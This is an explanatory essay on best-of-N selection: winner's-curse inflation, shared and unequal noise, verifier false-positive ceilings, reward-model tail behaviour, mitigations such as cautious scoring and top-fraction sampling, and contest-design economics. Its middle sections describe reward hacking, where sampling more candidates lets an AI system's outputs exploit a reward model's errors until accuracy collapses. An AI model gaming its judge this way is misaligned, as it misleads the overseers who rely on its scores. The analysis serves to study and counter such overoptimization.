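Inflation is greatest when the candidates are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for a model of repeated scoring, that real differences between candidates can only reduce the selection bias. An organiser who knows the size of the judge's errors but not the spread of quality can therefore use k(N) × e as an upper estimate. Smith and Winkler's three worthless alternatives reach this limit, since the analyst's average disappointment was 0.85, the same as k(3).

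### One good entry against many mediocre ones

So far every entry has come from the same distribution. Now suppose one contestant submits a single entry of quality 1 and a rival submits n entries of quality 0. The judge's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1.

With one entry on each side, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. The worse entry wins if this difference is negative, which has a probability of Φ(−1/√2), or 24%. With more entries, the good one has to beat the best score among n:

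P(good entry wins) = ∫ φ(x − 1) Φ(x)^n dx

The first factor is the chance that the good entry scores about x, and the second is the chance that all n rivals score below x.

| Mediocre entries, n | Average of their best score | Good entry wins | Volume wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76% | 24% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 49% | 51% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 32% | 68% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% | 92% |

The good entry's score averages 1 however many mediocre entries there are, while the best mediocre score tends to rise as more are submitted. Four mediocre entries are enough to make the rival who submits them a slight favourite.

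Psychologists use the same integral for experiments in which a person must pick one real signal from among several blanks. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) lists the lead that a signal needs for each success rate. A lead of 1.00 gives 76% success against one rival, and a lead of 0.99 gives 32% against ten, which confirms those two rows. An even chance requires a lead of 1.53 against ten rivals and about 3.2 against 999. Both figures are close to k(n), so a contestant with one entry needs an advantage of roughly k(n) × e to be an even match for n entries. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes a function that converts a success rate into the required lead.

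The winner's expected quality falls from 0.76 to 0.08 as the rival goes from one entry to a hundred. Extra entries did not lower it in the basic model, because each was as likely to be excellent as the entries already in the field. Here every added entry is worse than the good one and brings only another chance of a lucky error. Reading the scores differently would not help, because with equal noise the highest-scoring entry is still the one most likely to be good. The organiser would need other information, such as who submitted what.

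### Errors that the candidates share

Submitting more entries inflates the winning score only to the extent that the judge's errors differ between entries. If a contestant submits a hundred copies of one design and the judge makes the same error on every copy, the hundred entries have the same chance of winning as one. Near-copies help more than exact copies but less than entries with unrelated errors.

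Hu and Tang build this into their model of a loop that rewrites a language model's instructions. The loop scores each candidate by its gain over the current version, on one set of tasks:

measured gain = true gain + c + η

The shared error c is the same for every candidate, because all of them face the same tasks and the same current version. The individual error η differs between candidates, so it alone affects the choice. If its standard deviation is e_η, the reliability that matters for selection is

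R_w = s² / (s² + e_η²)

and the winner's gain is overstated on average by

(1 − R_w) × k(N) × √(s² + e_η²) + average of c

On a fresh set of tasks c averages zero. It may not do so on tasks that the loop has already used for selection.

If s = e = 1 and there are 16 candidates, as before, but half of the error variance is shared, inflation falls from 1.25 to 0.72 and the winner's true quality rises from 1.25 to 1.44. In any single report, the shared half still moves the winner's measured gain up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.71, which adding candidates doesn't reduce.

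Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared shared and separate test questions in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They ran one 7-billion-parameter model in eight configurations on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and used the results to simulate repeated selections with 64 questions in all. When every configuration answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average. When each answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 21.4 points. The winner was also 2.5 points less accurate than the best configuration when the questions were separate, compared with 0.4 points when they were shared.

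Sharing questions reduces the noise in this comparison in two ways. Each configuration answers eight times as many questions, and errors due to an easy or hard set of questions largely cancel. The highest of the eight errors averaged 24.1 points with separate questions and 5.2 with shared ones, a factor of 4.7. Eight times as many answers would by themselves cut the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, so the cancelling accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. A developer who pays for every answer the model writes gets only that factor of 1.7 at no extra cost.

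Many loops also require the winner to beat the current version, which inflates the winning score even when there is only one candidate. In Hu and Tang's example, a change makes the system worse by e and is scored with noise of standard deviation e. It passes only if the noise raises its score by more than e, which happens 16% of the time. Errors that large average 1.53e, so the loop records an average gain of 0.53e each time it accepts the change, while the system gets worse by e.

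### Why the noisiest entries win

Judges can often score some entries more precisely than others. A benchmark may cover one model's skills with fewer questions, or a panel may find an unconventional design hard to assess. Suppose the field is strong enough that winning takes a score of 2. An entry of quality 0 reaches that score 16% of the time if its noise has a standard deviation of 2, 2% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, and about three times in 100,000 if it is 0.5.

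Arbuzov calculates how precision affects the outcome when ten bidders compete for an object worth the same to each of them. The standard deviations of their errors in estimating its value range from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder wins 0.85% of the auctions and the noisiest wins 20.5%, whereas each would win 10% if precision made no difference. When the noisiest bidder wins, it overestimates the value by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.30 for the most precise.

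The same thing happens in school rankings, because a small school's average is based on few pupils. Arbuzov cites Howard Wainer's finding that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as their share of schools would predict. Small schools are also overrepresented at the bottom of such rankings, which suggests that the cause is noise rather than better teaching.

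When noise differs between entries, so does reliability, and the entry with the highest score may not have the highest expected quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1. An entry that scores 2 above the mean, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, has a reliability of 0.8 and an expected quality 1.6 above the mean. One that scores 3 above the mean, with a noise standard deviation of 2, has a reliability of 0.2 and an expected quality 0.6 above the mean. Shrinking each score towards the mean according to its reliability therefore reverses their order, which would not happen if the noise were equal.

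Unequal noise can also break the rule that more entries never hurt. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the judge affects the result of best-of-N only through the expected quality at each rank of the scores. In the basic model, expected quality always rises with score. It does not if the judge measures half of the candidates perfectly and the other half with noise of standard deviation 3, and cannot tell which is which. A candidate that scores 1.5 above the mean is then on average 0.87 better than the mean, but one that scores 4 above it is only 0.41 better, because nearly all scores that high come from the noisy half.

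Reward models have a similar weakness. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a reward model scores typical answers reasonably well, but as N grows it selects unusual ones that it has not learned to score. In the paper's test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 samples.

### What the model assumes

The basic formulas assume that quality and error are both normally distributed, that the error has the same spread for every entry and is unrelated to the entry's quality, and that the entries are independent draws from one distribution.

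The assumption of normality matters most when the score is a percentage from a short test. An AI model with a true accuracy of 96% cannot score above 100%, but the normal curve allows it to. Viakhirev and colleagues checked the normal model by simulating selections from real test results and measuring how far the winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best candidate. In three groups of eight simple classifiers, all more than 95% accurate and each tested on eight items of its own, the normal model predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4. Across all their settings, the actual excess was typically 89% of the prediction, rising from 60% with 16 test items in total to 96% with 1,024. The normal model underestimated the excess in 24 of 444 settings, by as much as a third.

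Without normality the possible inflation is much larger. For independent errors of any shape, Viakhirev and colleagues prove that the highest of N errors averages at most √((N − 1)/(2N)) times the square root of their summed variances. If all the errors have standard deviation e, this ceiling is

e × √((N − 1)/2)

The ceiling on inflation for four candidates is 1.22e, not far above the 1.03e expected from normally distributed errors. For 100 candidates the ceiling is 7.0e, compared with 2.5e for normal errors. Inflation reaches the ceiling only with an unusual mixture of errors, which none of the tested groups came close to, so the ceiling is more useful as a safety margin than as a forecast.

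Errors can also depend on quality. Near the top of a scale an excellent entry has more room to lose points than to gain them, and some judges overrate polished but weak work. If g is the covariance between error and quality, the share of the winner's lead that is real is no longer R but

(s² + g) / (s² + e² + 2g)

A negative g means the judge tends to overrate weak entries and underrate strong ones. If g falls below −s², which is possible only when e is larger than s, the share is negative. The winner is then worse on average than an entry picked at random, and adding entries lowers the winner's average quality further.

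## Finding the point at which more candidates make the choice worse

In the equal-noise normal model, adding candidates inflates the winning score but never lowers the winner's expected quality. Many real judges don't fit that model. With some, the choice starts to get worse at fewer than ten candidates, while with others it keeps improving for thousands.

### The ceiling on a pass-or-fail judge

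Suppose a system samples answers to one question until a verifier passes one, and returns that answer. Its accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing answers that are correct. With p again the chance that a sampled answer is correct, and τ and f the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates, that share is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

The number of samples does not appear in this formula, which Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, also derive.

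For a verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 82%, if the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the ceiling drops to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0475), or 49%, so the system returns a wrong answer slightly more often than a right one.

False positives matter much more here than false negatives. On the harder question, a verifier that passed every correct answer would raise the ceiling only from 49% to 51%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 65%. Raising it to 95% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.25%.

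One answer from a strong model can therefore beat any number of answers from a weak one. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task, kept the programs that passed the original unit tests, and ran those on much larger hidden test suites. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs failed the hidden tests. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

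In one HumanEval task, for example, a program must return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded every number down to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are of little use for judging current ones, but the comparison applies to any two models. If the strong model's accuracy on one attempt is above the weak model's ceiling, more sampling will not make the weak model as accurate as the strong one.

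### When another attempt is worth the risk

If giving no answer is as bad as giving a wrong one, more attempts never lower accuracy on a single question and only bring it closer to the ceiling. But a wrong answer is often worse than none, because a hidden bug can do more harm than a message saying that no program passed.

Several rejections also suggest that a task is hard, because a model solves easy tasks within a few attempts. A passing answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The verifier passes every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

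The verifier then rejects 0.75 × 0.13, or about 10%, of the programs for an easy task and 0.75 × 0.87, or about 65%, of those for a hard one. One rejection lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to

(0.58 × 0.0975) / (0.58 × 0.0975 + 0.42 × 0.6525) = 17%

The table below continues in the same way. The last column compares the harm from a wrong program with the benefit of a correct one, which counts as 1.

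| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that a passing program is correct | Worth making if a wrong program costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 42% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 38% | 0.62 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a developer should stop after two attempts, even if sampling is free. If the harm is ten times the good, the developer should not use the system at all.

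The researchers also replayed their real samples in random order. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the harm was smaller, many more attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama models, because their false positives rose slowly with further attempts, while those of Llama 3.1 70B rose steeply. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

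### What a small trial cannot reveal

An organiser can turn a judge that gives scores into a verifier by passing every answer that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds.

Best-of-N in effect raises its own threshold, because the winning score climbs as N grows. Dorner and colleagues prove that for very large N its accuracy approaches

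mp / (mp + 1 − p)

where m is the slope of the ROC curve at its strictest end. This slope measures how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top. If half of the answers are correct but wrong ones are twice as likely to get a top score, m is 0.5 and accuracy heads towards 33%.

They also give the accuracy for any N:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(f)^(N−1) df

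The integral runs over false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and ψ(f) is the share of all answers that score below the corresponding threshold. The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong answer wins. Any of the N answers could be the winner, each is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the other N − 1 must all score below the winner.

The formula implies that accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never gets steeper from the strict end to the lenient end. An answer with a higher score is then at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score. Accuracy can fall only if, in some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones.

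Going from one candidate to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where p is the probability that a single candidate is correct and A is the probability that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. With p = 0.5 and A = 0.75, the gain is 12.5 percentage points. But A is an average over all pairs, so it barely depends on the few highest scores, which decide the result when the number of candidates, N, is large. Dorner and colleagues prove that almost any results up to a given N are compatible with accuracy approaching either 0% or 100% as N grows.

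The problem also appeared in their experiments with real models. On one GSM8K question, several judges gave nearly identical accuracy with up to three candidates but diverged with more. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as judges when there were few candidates, but a gap opened as the number grew. A trial with four candidates is therefore not enough to justify using a thousand.

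Sampling until an answer clears a fixed threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, if the ROC curve is concave. The advantage disappears at large N. The threshold method is also harder to run, because the developer doesn't know in advance how many samples a question will need and can't easily generate them all at once.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

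*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between correct and incorrect answers. Among N answers, about pN are correct and (1 − p)N are incorrect. The system succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one.

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the means mostly decide the result at small N, because the judge is comparing typical answers. At large N the spreads decide it, because the highest score rises faster in the group with the larger standard deviation. This produces four patterns:

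| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins in the long run. The rise and fall in the second row is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a judge's errors.

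To estimate where the incorrect group catches up, Yano and colleagues approximate the highest of n scores by the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting the two highest scores equal gives

√(2 ln n) = (difference of means) / (difference of spreads)

and therefore a turning scale of

n = exp((difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of spreads)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.4, the turning scale is exp(3.125), or about 23 samples. If the spreads differ by only 0.2, it is exp(12.5), or about 270,000 samples.

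The researchers say the turning scale is not exactly the best value of N, although the two agreed well in their simulations. The turning scale can also be much larger than the best value. The next table gives the accuracy of best-of-N when half of the answers are correct, the means differ by 1 and the correct answers have a spread of 1.

| Candidates, N | Accuracy, incorrect spread 1.4 | Accuracy, incorrect spread 1.2 |
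|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 67% | 74% |
| 23 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 56% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 72% |
| 270,000 | 4% | 62% |

Accuracy peaks at about 8 candidates when the spreads differ by 0.4 and at about 100 when they differ by 0.2. With the 0.2 difference, accuracy has fallen 16 points from its peak by the time N reaches the turning scale. Accuracy starts to fall once the typical winning score is so high that a higher one would be less likely to belong to a correct candidate. This happens well before the incorrect group has caught up.

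The turning scale is also very sensitive to measurement error. A spread difference of 0.3 puts it at about 260 samples, but if that difference is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the turning scale could be anywhere from 23 to 270,000 samples. When the spreads are close to 1, reducing the standard error of their difference to about 0.1 takes roughly 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to the same question.

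### How often real judges show the pattern

Yano and colleagues used a collection of 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers. The researchers then drew N answers at random, repeated the draw 1,000 times, and recorded how often the highest-scoring answer was correct.

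In the reported averages, correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in all 18 combinations of reward model, problem set and answering model, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Of the individual problems, 71% met both conditions for an eventual decline.

The stopping rule tries to detect, without labels, when more samples would make the choice worse. After each new answer, it fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores so far and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the other curve has the larger spread and the number of samples has reached the estimated turning scale, but never before 32 samples.

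The next table shows accuracy with four of the reward models, on all problems and on those where the researchers found reward hacking. "Stopped" means the stopping rule was used with a budget of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | All, stopped | Hacked, N = 32 | Hacked, N = 8,192 | Hacked, stopped | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
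| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

Overall accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 samples with all four models, even though it collapsed on some problems. A single average would have hidden the collapse. The collapse is so large partly because the group is made up of problems where things went wrong.

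Overall accuracy kept rising even though 71% of problems met the conditions for a decline, perhaps because some turning points lie beyond 8,192 samples. Another likely reason is that a large variance does not always mean many high scores. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail below the average than above it with all six reward models, so part of their extra spread came from very low scores, which cannot win. The normal curve also often fit the scores poorly. In one set of mathematics problems, it passed a test of fit for the incorrect answers' scores in only 9% of cases with the largest Skywork model built on Qwen.

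The stopping rule saved between a fifth and a third of the samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it prevented only part of the collapse. One reason may be that it relies on the turning scale, so sampling can continue long after accuracy has peaked. The rule can also stop too early if incorrect answers have the higher mean but correct ones have the larger spread, which happened in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 would cut these cases to 0.4%, but the rule could then act on only 57% of problems instead of 71%.

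### Measuring the curve directly

An organiser with labelled answers can skip the normal curves and calculate accuracy at each N from the data. Suppose there are M labelled answers to a question, ranked by the judge's score. The answer in place j wins a random draw of N answers if the draw includes it and takes the other N − 1 from the M − j answers below it. The probability of this is

C(M − j, N − 1) / C(M, N)

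where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the correct answers gives the accuracy of best-of-N on that question. For graded quality, the organiser multiplies each probability by the answer's label before adding.

Suppose a judge ranks four answers, from best to worst, as wrong, right, wrong, right. One answer drawn at random is correct half the time. If the judge chooses between two drawn at random, the top-ranked answer wins in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two and the third in one. Only the second-ranked answer of these three is right, so accuracy is 33%. It falls to 25% with three candidates and to zero with all four.

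The pool should be several times larger than the largest N to be tested, because when N is close to the pool size M, nearly every draw has the same winner. The organiser should also plot hard and easy questions separately, because gains on one group can hide losses on the other. A curve that is still rising at the largest N measured may still fall at larger N.

### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

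Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton drew curves of this kind in their 2022 paper on reward model overoptimization. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained others to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for outputs that an imitation scored highly, the stand-in's scores for those outputs first rose and then fell. Later researchers have mostly argued about whether to blame best-of-N itself or the use of too many samples.

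Audrey Huang and colleagues argued in 2025 that best-of-N is suboptimal even with the best N. They measured success by expected true reward and assumed that the reward model's squared error is small on typical answers. They proposed an alternative that penalises answers the model would rarely write, as Sriraman and Block (2026) describe in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. It avoids the decline at large N, but in the experiments that Huang's group ran, well-tuned best-of-N mostly gave better answers or needed fewer samples.

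Adam Block is an author of both papers. The 2026 paper replaces expected reward with win rate, the probability that a person or other trusted judge prefers the chosen answer to a comparison answer. It measures the reward model's error, ε, by how often the model misorders two typical answers, with partial disagreements over ties counting half. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under plain sampling, so it can multiply this error by at most N. Up to constant factors, its win rate falls short of a better model's by no more than

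N × ε × log(1/ε) + coverage gap

The coverage gap reflects how often the better model gives answers that N samples are unlikely to include. It shrinks as N grows while the first term increases, and the best N balances the two. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no other way of choosing from the same samples and scores can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. The guarantee is weak for large N. If a reward model misorders 5% of pairs, then ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound on the win-rate shortfall reaches 1 at 20 candidates. It then guarantees nothing, because a win rate cannot fall short by more than 1.

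The two results are compatible because a win rate counts every loss equally, however bad the losing answer is. If selection makes an answer one unit better 99% of the time and 200 units worse 1% of the time, it has a 99% win rate but lowers the expected reward by about one unit. Win rate is a reasonable target for a writing assistant whose users can ignore a poor draft. Expected reward is safer where a rare bad choice does great harm. If answers can only be right or wrong, the two measures agree, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in both papers.

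### Selection rules that tolerate more candidates

The organiser can also have the system choose at random from the top 1/M of the candidates, as Sriraman and Block propose, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With M = 8 and 800 candidates, the system picks one of the best-scoring 100. More samples then give a better estimate of where the top eighth begins, without pushing the choice towards ever more extreme scores. In the example with spreads of 1 and 1.4, this rule is right about 68% of the time for any large N, while best-of-10,000 is right 18% of the time. The method makes a large N safe, but the organiser still needs labelled data to choose M.

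Pessimistic scoring keeps the rule of taking the highest score but lowers the scores of unusual answers. Yu and colleagues call their version "caution". They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features from typical answers. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones, so its error indicates how far the reward model is from familiar ground. The system then selects on

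reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to 512 answers to each question in three sets: GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers trained the small network on GSM8K answers only.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak → N = 512 | MATH-500, peak → N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak → N = 512 |
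|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline in every case but did not remove it. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that its scores made the choice worse there. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry first out of 1,000, and the caution penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so the method may work partly by favouring answers in the usual format. This would help less on tasks where good answers look very different from one another.

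Majority of the Bests, a 2025 method by Amin Rakhsha and colleagues, combines best-of-N with voting. The system repeatedly draws a smaller random set from its existing answers, records the final answer the judge rates highest in each set, and returns the most frequent winner. Suppose the correct answer wins 40% of draws of eight and three wrong answers win 20% each. Ordinary best-of-8 is right 40% of the time, but with a large enough pool the vote will almost always pick the correct answer. The vote fails if a wrong answer wins more draws than the correct one. The method also needs final answers that the system can match, such as numbers, so it does not suit essays or designs.

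### Judges with almost no false positives

More candidates are much safer if the judge cannot pass a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues call such a judge an oracle verifier and give the proof checker as their example. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the rules. They surveyed 20 papers on verifiers, and all eight that used an oracle used a proof checker.

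If the false-positive rate f is 0, the verifier ceiling is 100% for any model that is sometimes right. Suppose a model proves a difficult theorem in one attempt out of 1,000 and the checker accepts 90% of its correct proofs. The system needs about 1,100 attempts on average, but the first proof that passes is correct. If the checker also accepted 5% of incorrect proofs, fewer than 2% of the proofs that passed would be correct. False negatives only increase the number of attempts needed, unless the checker rejects every correct proof the model can write.

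The guarantee covers the formal statement given to the checker, which may differ from the question someone meant to ask. If a translation mistake makes the statement easier to prove, a valid proof can pass without answering the original question. Even rare mistakes of this kind matter on very difficult problems. With the same model, if one wrong attempt in 1,000 passed for this reason, the ceiling would fall from 100% to 47%.

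## How contestants respond to the size of the field and to noise

The calculations so far have taken the entries as given. But people and firms decide whether to enter, how hard to work and how much risk to take, and those decisions depend on the number of rivals and how reliably the judge recognises good work. A larger field can make each entry worse, and a noisier judge can attract weaker contestants.

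### The case for only two contestants

Many economists advise against open entry because each new rival lowers everyone's chance of winning, which reduces the reward for effort. In some models, the ideal number of contestants is two.

Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, consider firms that compete for a prize by doing research. Each firm pays a fixed cost to take part and then chooses how much research to do. Its chance of winning is its share of the total. If m firms compete for a prize P and a unit of research costs each of them c, each firm does

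P(m − 1) / (m²c)

units. Going from two firms to ten cuts each firm's research from 0.25P/c to 0.09P/c. Total research still rises, from 0.5P/c to 0.9P/c, so discouragement alone does not explain why two is best.

The explanation is that the organiser can charge for entry. Firms with few rivals expect a profit, which the organiser can recover through an entry fee. After fees, buying a total of Z units of research costs the organiser

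Zc + m × fixed cost

Each extra firm raises the organiser's net cost by exactly that firm's fixed cost. Suppose the organiser wants 50,000 units of research in total, at $1 each, and each firm has a fixed cost of $1,000. With two firms, the prize must be $100,000, but each firm will pay an entry fee of $24,000, so the net cost is $52,000. With five firms, the prize falls to $62,500 and the fee to $1,500, and the net cost is $55,000. A single firm would win without doing any research, so the minimum is two. When firms' costs differ, the proof also requires that the highest-cost entrant's cost, relative to the average, does not fall as the field grows.

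In this model, only the total amount of research affects the quality of the best result, so one firm that does ten units of research is as likely to find an excellent design as ten firms that do one unit each. This equivalence is doubtful if a firm's later attempts resemble its first.

### The case for a larger field

In their 2001 work on testing product concepts, Ely Dahan and Haim Mendelson treat each attempt as an independent draw from a distribution of quality. The best number of parallel attempts then depends on the distribution's upper tail, or how often exceptional results occur. If quality is normally distributed, going from 10 entries to 100 raises the best one, on average, from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If instead the chance that an entry is worth more than x is 1/x², for x above 1, the same increase more than triples the average value of the best entry,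 from 5.7 to 17.7.

In Dahan and Mendelson's model, one attempt does not affect another. Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu let contestants respond to one another in a 2008 model, and found that either open or restricted entry can be better. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani point out in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011) that the best field is larger than incentives alone would suggest, because more entries also mean more chances of a good one.

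### When drafts become nearly free

Contestants who can make several drafts must also decide when to stop. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's search contest, each of N contestants keeps drafting until a draft lands in the top fraction Nc/W of the distribution, where c is the cost per draft and W is the prize.

A draft exactly at the cutoff is worthless, because every rival will submit something better. A contestant holding one is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so the expected gain from one more draft must equal its cost, c. The new draft clears the cutoff with probability p. If it does, it is as likely to be the best as any other of the N submissions, so it is worth W/N on average. Setting pW/N equal to c gives p = Nc/W, which determines the cutoff.

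The next table extends the earlier example, with ten contestants and a prize of $100,000, to cheaper drafts.

| Cost per draft | Acceptable drafts | Drafts per contestant | Drafts in total | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Top 10% | 10 | 100 | $100,000 |
| $10 | Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| $0.10 | Top 0.001% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 |

When drafts become cheaper, contestants save nothing, because they make more drafts and raise their standards until their costs use up the value of the prize. The organiser gets a better winner, as long as someone can tell the good drafts from the bad.

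The total number of drafts is W/c on average, whatever the number of contestants. Two contestants make as many drafts between them as ten would, but each is choosier. When drafts cost $1,000, two contestants each hold out for the top 2%, and the better submission lies on average 0.67% from the top of the distribution. With ten contestants the figure is 0.91%. More generally, the probability that the winner misses the top d of the distribution is

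(1 − dW/(Nc))^N

for any d up to Nc/W. This probability rises with N, so two contestants are best whatever the distribution of quality.

The result changes when a deadline limits the number of drafts. Curtis Taylor's 1995 model of research tournaments has such a deadline, and Taylor concluded that contestants always become less choosy as rivals join. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that his derivation left out a term. If each contestant can make up to k drafts and submit the best, the share a of drafts that a contestant would reject satisfies

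c/W = (1 − a) × [(1 − a^(kN)) / (N(1 − a^k)) − a^(k(N − 1))]

The table solves this for a limit of two drafts, each costing 1% of the prize, and compares it with unlimited drafting.

| Contestants, N | Acceptable first drafts, limit of two | Acceptable drafts, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top 10% | Top 2% |
| 5 | Top 5.7% | Top 5% |
| 10 | Top 4.2% | Top 10% |
| 20 | Top 3.4% | Top 20% |
| 50 | Top 5.4% | Top 50% |
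| 80 | Top 75% | Top 80% |

When contestants are limited to two drafts, their standards for the first draft rise as the field grows, then collapse. A contestant with a mediocre first draft can still win if every rival runs out of drafts without producing a good one. Each extra rival makes that less likely, so a second draft becomes more attractive. Taylor's derivation omitted this effect. In a very large field, though, each contestant's chance of winning is too small to justify a second draft.

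A limit on drafts can also make a larger field worthwhile. A contestant with two attempts will rarely reach the far upper tail, however high its standards. If the tail is heavy enough, the organiser gains more from the new contestants' extra attempts than it loses from any fall in standards. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove this for Pareto distributions, a standard heavy-tailed family. They point to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that funded many COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel, as a case with these features.

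### Evidence from 9,661 programming contests

TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, divided its contestants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gave every room the same problems. Some rooms had fewer people because registrants did not show up or the total did not divide evenly. Boudreau and colleagues used records from 2001 to 2007 that covered 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting one room's attempts at one problem as a contest. They compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the contestants' past ratings, so differences between rooms should mostly reflect the number of rivals.

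Each extra contestant lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points, from a mean of 283. The best score fell by 0.88 points, which is not statistically different from zero. Larger fields discouraged contestants but also gave more chances of an exceptional result, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The balance depended on the problem. TopCoder's designers labelled each problem with the areas of knowledge it required, such as geometry or sorting. Problems with one label could usually be solved by a standard method. In one such problem, contestants had to work out how many overlapping playing cards it would take to reach a given distance past the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A basketball problem combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 contestants who opened it solved it.

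| Effect of one extra contestant | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.63 | −0.88 |
| One area of knowledge | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Several areas of knowledge | −2.32 | +2.19 |

Going from 15 to 20 contestants would lower the best score by about 27 points on a problem from one area and raise it by about 11 points on a problem from several. The difference between these effects is statistically significant, but the gain on problems from several areas is less certain. That gain is 2.19 points per added contestant. If the estimates for the two types of problem are independent, the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 1.9 points for it, so the true effect could be zero.

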